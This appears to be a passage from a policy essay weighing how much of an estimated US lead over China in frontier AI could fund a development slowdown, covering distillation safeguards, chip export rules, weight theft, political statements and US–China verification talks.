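ChinaTalk's example is close to the bottom row. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies wait six months longer to release models, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models and the balance hardly changes. In the top row, China appears to have almost caught up, but the United States is no worse off. An administration that judged by released models might then abandon the policy even though it had done no strategic harm.

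ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American AI companies revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones. The Chinese companies start from a low base. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

American companies are already trying to prevent distillation without delaying anything. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

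The copiers have some ways around this. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A developer who uses Claude to write software can see every action it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden, and can check the code by running it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways past its safeguards.

If the safeguards worked, China would fall further behind, but a release delay would then slow it less because it would already be copying less. Advocates of slowing down therefore shouldn't count the same six months as a gain from both the safeguards and the delay.

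### Chips and stolen weights

The United States can also try to slow China directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on *remote access*, or renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that a foreign data centre now needs a licence for its chips if it gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Existing providers have about three months to get one.

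Chinese companies depend heavily on this compute. ChinaTalk estimates that it makes up a fifth of China's supply, and a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress puts remote access at nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips at another fifth, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* in Mint.

It isn't clear how many months the rule would set China back. ChinaTalk estimates six. By the Institute for Progress's conversion from compute to time, losing a third of its frontier compute would set China back about two months, and losing all its rented and smuggled chips less than three. This conversion may underestimate the delay, because a flagship model needs one very large cluster of recent chips, and a company that loses its only such cluster can't replace it with many small ones. A person familiar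 with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu's next model, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Chinese companies have some alternatives. Mint reports that middlemen might lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and that many of Nvidia's less advanced H200 chips are said to be in Hong Kong. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Smuggling continued under the earlier controls, so a plan that relies on China being short of chips could fail months before anyone in Washington noticed.

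Stolen weights would be worse. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it. Theft could wipe out a seven-month lead in an afternoon, though the thief would still need compute to build anything better. Delaying release does not by itself protect the weights, because the company's most valuable model stays on its computers for longer. But if companies use the delay to improve security, as Anthropic says it is doing during its six-week delay, slowing down could protect more of the lead than it uses up.

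### How much slowing the lead could pay for

If China keeps its present pace, a complete American halt shortens the lead by one month every month. If the United States continues at half speed instead, the lead lasts twice as long as it would under a halt, and at three-quarters speed it lasts four times as long.

| Estimate of the lead | Complete halt | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
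| Sacks, 6–9 months | 6–9 months | 12–18 months | 24–36 months |
| 80,000 Hours, 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Epoch, about 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| ChinaTalk, including unreleased models, about 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Amodei, at most 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 12–24 months | 24–48 months |
| ChinaTalk, if China couldn't follow, 13–14 months | 13–14 months | 26–28 months | 52–56 months |

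The last row shows roughly how long China would take to pass the United States by itself, not the size of the present lead. The true answer for a slowdown probably falls between that figure and those in the rows above. A slower leader also leaves less to copy, so the upper rows are somewhat pessimistic. But all the figures assume the United States uses up its entire lead, which few American politicians would agree to.

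Some proposals would delay the United States by less than its estimated lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland says these figures are very uncertain and assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Two months is less than a third of the US lead that Epoch estimates, but five months would use up most of it.

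The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work is harder to fit within the American lead. A one-year delay is just within the top of his own range for the lead, but a two-year delay exceeds every estimate in the table. No plausible lead is long enough for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

The many-revolvers objection is weak against a waiting period or a delay of a few months, even if China does not slow down in response. It is much stronger against a halt of several years. The people who want such a halt mostly agree, which is why they want a treaty.

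### Why Trump and Amodei want to stay ahead

In September Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reported, and he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told reporters the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way.

Trump's slogan and Sacks's remark that "every month counts" both apply to countries the idea that only the first system matters. If the winner takes everything and the finish is close, giving up two months could be a terrible mistake. But Trump doesn't say what the finish line is, and a race that AI itself might win calls for more care than his slogan suggests.

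Amodei wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead. He writes that they can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He believes these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

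His fear is partly about who would control AI, so better safety work in Chinese laboratories wouldn't remove it. He writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". That is a serious reason to care who is first, but it supports using some of the lead to slow down as well as protecting the rest, because a lead doesn't help against an AI system that the leader can't control.

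It is hard to know when the US lead is big enough to allow a slowdown. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research centre GovAI, recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks no number would satisfy them. Chinese models have trailed in tests throughout the past year, yet commentators keep announcing that China is catching up. Qian thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and generalize from a few striking examples. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

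Qian's argument is about psychology, and she can't prove that a larger lead would reassure no one. But she has identified a way to test people who say they would slow down if the United States were further ahead, which is to ask them now how many months of lead would be enough. Another problem is that one way to widen the lead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what Amodei wants to slow down.

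### What China has said

Chinese officials criticized Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

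The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the Global Times, as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China while also wanting to hold China back. Both outlets belong to governments that have an interest in discrediting American export controls, but Xiang has a point, because controls that buy time for a slowdown also make China less likely to join it. Amodei could answer that a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to make a deal.

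These officials acknowledged the danger. Chen Yixin, a top security official, published an essay the day after Amodei's, warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. So each government has an official who sees the other's AI as the threat.

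Researchers in Chinese laboratories also make the many-revolvers objection. In September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off or even sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still develop and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded (translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems.

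Liu's post is one employee's opinion and isn't evidence of DeepSeek's policy. But it shows how the licence reply applies between countries. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for China to control the AI frontier, and Liu thinks much the same about Anthropic, so each can cite the other as a reason to continue.

Some Chinese executives sound eager to race. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model by early 2027, Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), replied that it "won't take that long".

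But the Chinese government has slowed its own companies before. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. The regulators cared mostly about political content, and American companies weren't slowing down. The episode shows that Chinese leaders will accept a delay of months when they think the technology threatens something they value, though not that they would copy an American pause. Sheehan thinks they could use the same system if they came to fear AI cyberattacks.

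### Pausing first and then negotiating

Under Lifland's plan, the United States would pause first, negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This is Irving's conditional pause applied to a country, but without a fixed deadline.

Negotiators would have about seven months before China drew level, by Epoch's estimate, and perhaps twice that before it pulled ahead. That could be enough time or far too little. Bush got Gorbachev's answer on short-range weapons in eight days, but Gorbachev halted nuclear tests for nineteen months without getting a matching halt. The plan also depends on judging whether China is "determined to race", which would be hard if its government were stalling to use up the American lead. Announcing a deadline in advance and holding some of the lead in reserve would make stalling less attractive.

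Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue more optimistically, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) on the legal site Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. They are right if the race is a stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. But a state also needs to believe that its rival sees things the same way. If either government thinks winning is worth the risk, it would be better off agreeing to hold back and then cheating. Trump's remarks suggest that he may think winning is worth the risk, and outsiders know much less about what Xi Jinping thinks.

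Even if both governments preferred restraint, they would need a way to check on each other. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan make this argument in *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust*, an article published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expected the September summit between Trump and Xi to disappoint the executives who had called for pacing. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

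ChinaTalk's two scenarios differ greatly in how easily a rival could check them. A cap on compute is the easiest to check, because large data centres are visible and the most advanced chips come from few suppliers. A limit on automated research would need inspectors inside the laboratories. A promise to hold models back before release is nearly impossible to check, because outsiders can't see unreleased models. The delays that would reduce the United States' lead least would therefore also do least to reassure China, so they suit a country acting alone better than a treaty.

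The two governments have begun formal talks, but with smaller aims. In September their trade negotiators discussed AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

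On 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, because two countries can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure them.

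The day before the Shenzhen summit opened, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nothing Bessent listed would slow research in either country.
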